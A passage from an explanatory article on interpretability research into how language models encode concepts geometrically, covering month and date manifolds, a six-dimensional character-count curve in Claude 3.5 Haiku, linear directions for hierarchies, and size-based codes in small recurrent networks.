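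A model based on word pairs gives each word one fixed vector, so it can't represent the effect of context. For example, its vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb. Karkada and colleagues had to leave "May" out when they computed the components for their word vectors, but they kept it for Gemma, which can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the month from the verb. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, which makes its states for 1735 and 1835 more alike than the theory predicts.

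Context can even change the shape that a concept's hidden states form. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) compared how well circles, lines, clusters and other shapes fitted the hidden states for dates. In three small models, a circle fitted best when the question was who did something first, and separate clusters did when the question was about the season. Adding noise to the dimensions that carried these shapes made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random dimensions had little effect. Word statistics may explain a model's default shape, but not how the model adapts it to a question.

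### A curve that counts characters

The curves for months and years concern the meaning of words. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curve for a quantity that a model has to compute as it reads, the number of characters in the current line. They studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of the character count although its input consists of tokens of varying length.

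A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not store the count along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the 150 averages, they needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through six dimensions.

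Removing these six dimensions at one early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the state's position in those dimensions with the average position for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Both results are evidence that the model uses the curve to predict line breaks.

The model has to compare the count with the width of the text line, and a single direction is poorly suited to this because attention heads compare vectors by their dot products. If a count c and a width w were both positions along one direction, their product would be largest for the largest numbers, whether or not c was close to w. For two points on a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one quantity's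 curve to line up with the other's at a particular offset, so that a large dot product means the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

At the other extreme, 150 perpendicular directions, one for each count, would use many dimensions and would not make neighbouring counts similar. The six-dimensional curve is a compromise. Squeezing the curve into fewer dimensions also produces ripples, as it does for the years.

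### Covering a curve with single directions

Single directions can still describe a curve piece by piece. Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned directions, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two directions were active at once, and combining neighbouring directions closely reproduced the 150 averages. The researchers regard the ten directions and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing.

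Twelve directions, each pointing at one month, can cover the month circle in the same way. April scores 1 along its own direction, while March and May score 0.87, so a cut-off of 0.9 picks out April alone. One direction is therefore enough to detect any one month.

Using separate probes splits a single quantity into a list of parts. Twelve separate month probes don't show that April lies between March and May unless someone compares their directions, and none of them shows that going forward a month is always the same rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". The added complexity is small for weekdays, since the model seems to represent them as seven separate states. For a character count, the curve makes the comparison with the line width much easier to understand.

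### Hierarchies in 150 to 250 dimensions

Many simple features counted together can also produce a large number of dimensions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied how four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters represent hierarchies such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. For each level of a hierarchy, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues fitted a linear map from the state for a member, such as "Osaka", to the state for its parent, "Japan". They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent.

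In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best-matching direction identified the correct parent for 52% to 93% of new examples, depending on the subject. The researchers also subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, for example to make the model place Paris in Germany. This made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases. Both scores were highest when the map used about 150 to 250 of the hidden states' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions.

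That range describes a whole family of concepts, and each parent still has a single direction. The location hierarchy alone has 263 parents at the level above cities, and K parents can need up to K − 1 dimensions even if none of them is irreducible. The result is therefore compatible with one direction per concept. It counts against one general direction for "is part of", because directions fitted on one subject, such as places, lost much of their effect on another, such as people. The directions transferred between subjects much better for reading than for control.

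### Codes that use length instead of direction

Not every code can be split into pieces that each have a single direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. These networks update one hidden state at each step, so the state after the last symbol has to contain the whole sequence.

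The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the state, store a symbol along the same direction whatever its position in the sequence. The position determines the size. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. To store the digits 3, 5 and 2 in one number, write

3 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 3.52

All three digits lie along the same line and differ only in scale. The first is easy to read, but reading the second requires subtracting the first, which no weighted sum can do. The network does it by feeding each digit it produces back into its state, which removes that digit so the next can be read. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion.

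They tested three possible codes by trying to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence. The table gives the share of attempts that produced exactly the intended output:

| Assumed code | 64 entries | 128 entries | 256 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Separate dimensions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
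| A different size for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The first two codes are linear, and both fail in the smallest networks. With 30 symbols and nine positions, giving each combination its own direction would take 270 directions in only 64 dimensions, while the code based on size needs 30. The result in the last row isn't enough to identify the code, because the same intervention also works in large networks that use separate dimensions.

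This is a narrow counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The code suits sequences that a network reads out in a fixed order, because it gives no direct access to the middle of the sequence. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small networks of an older type and didn't test transformers. They suspect that large language models could develop something similar, because their hidden states also have to represent far more features than they have dimensions.
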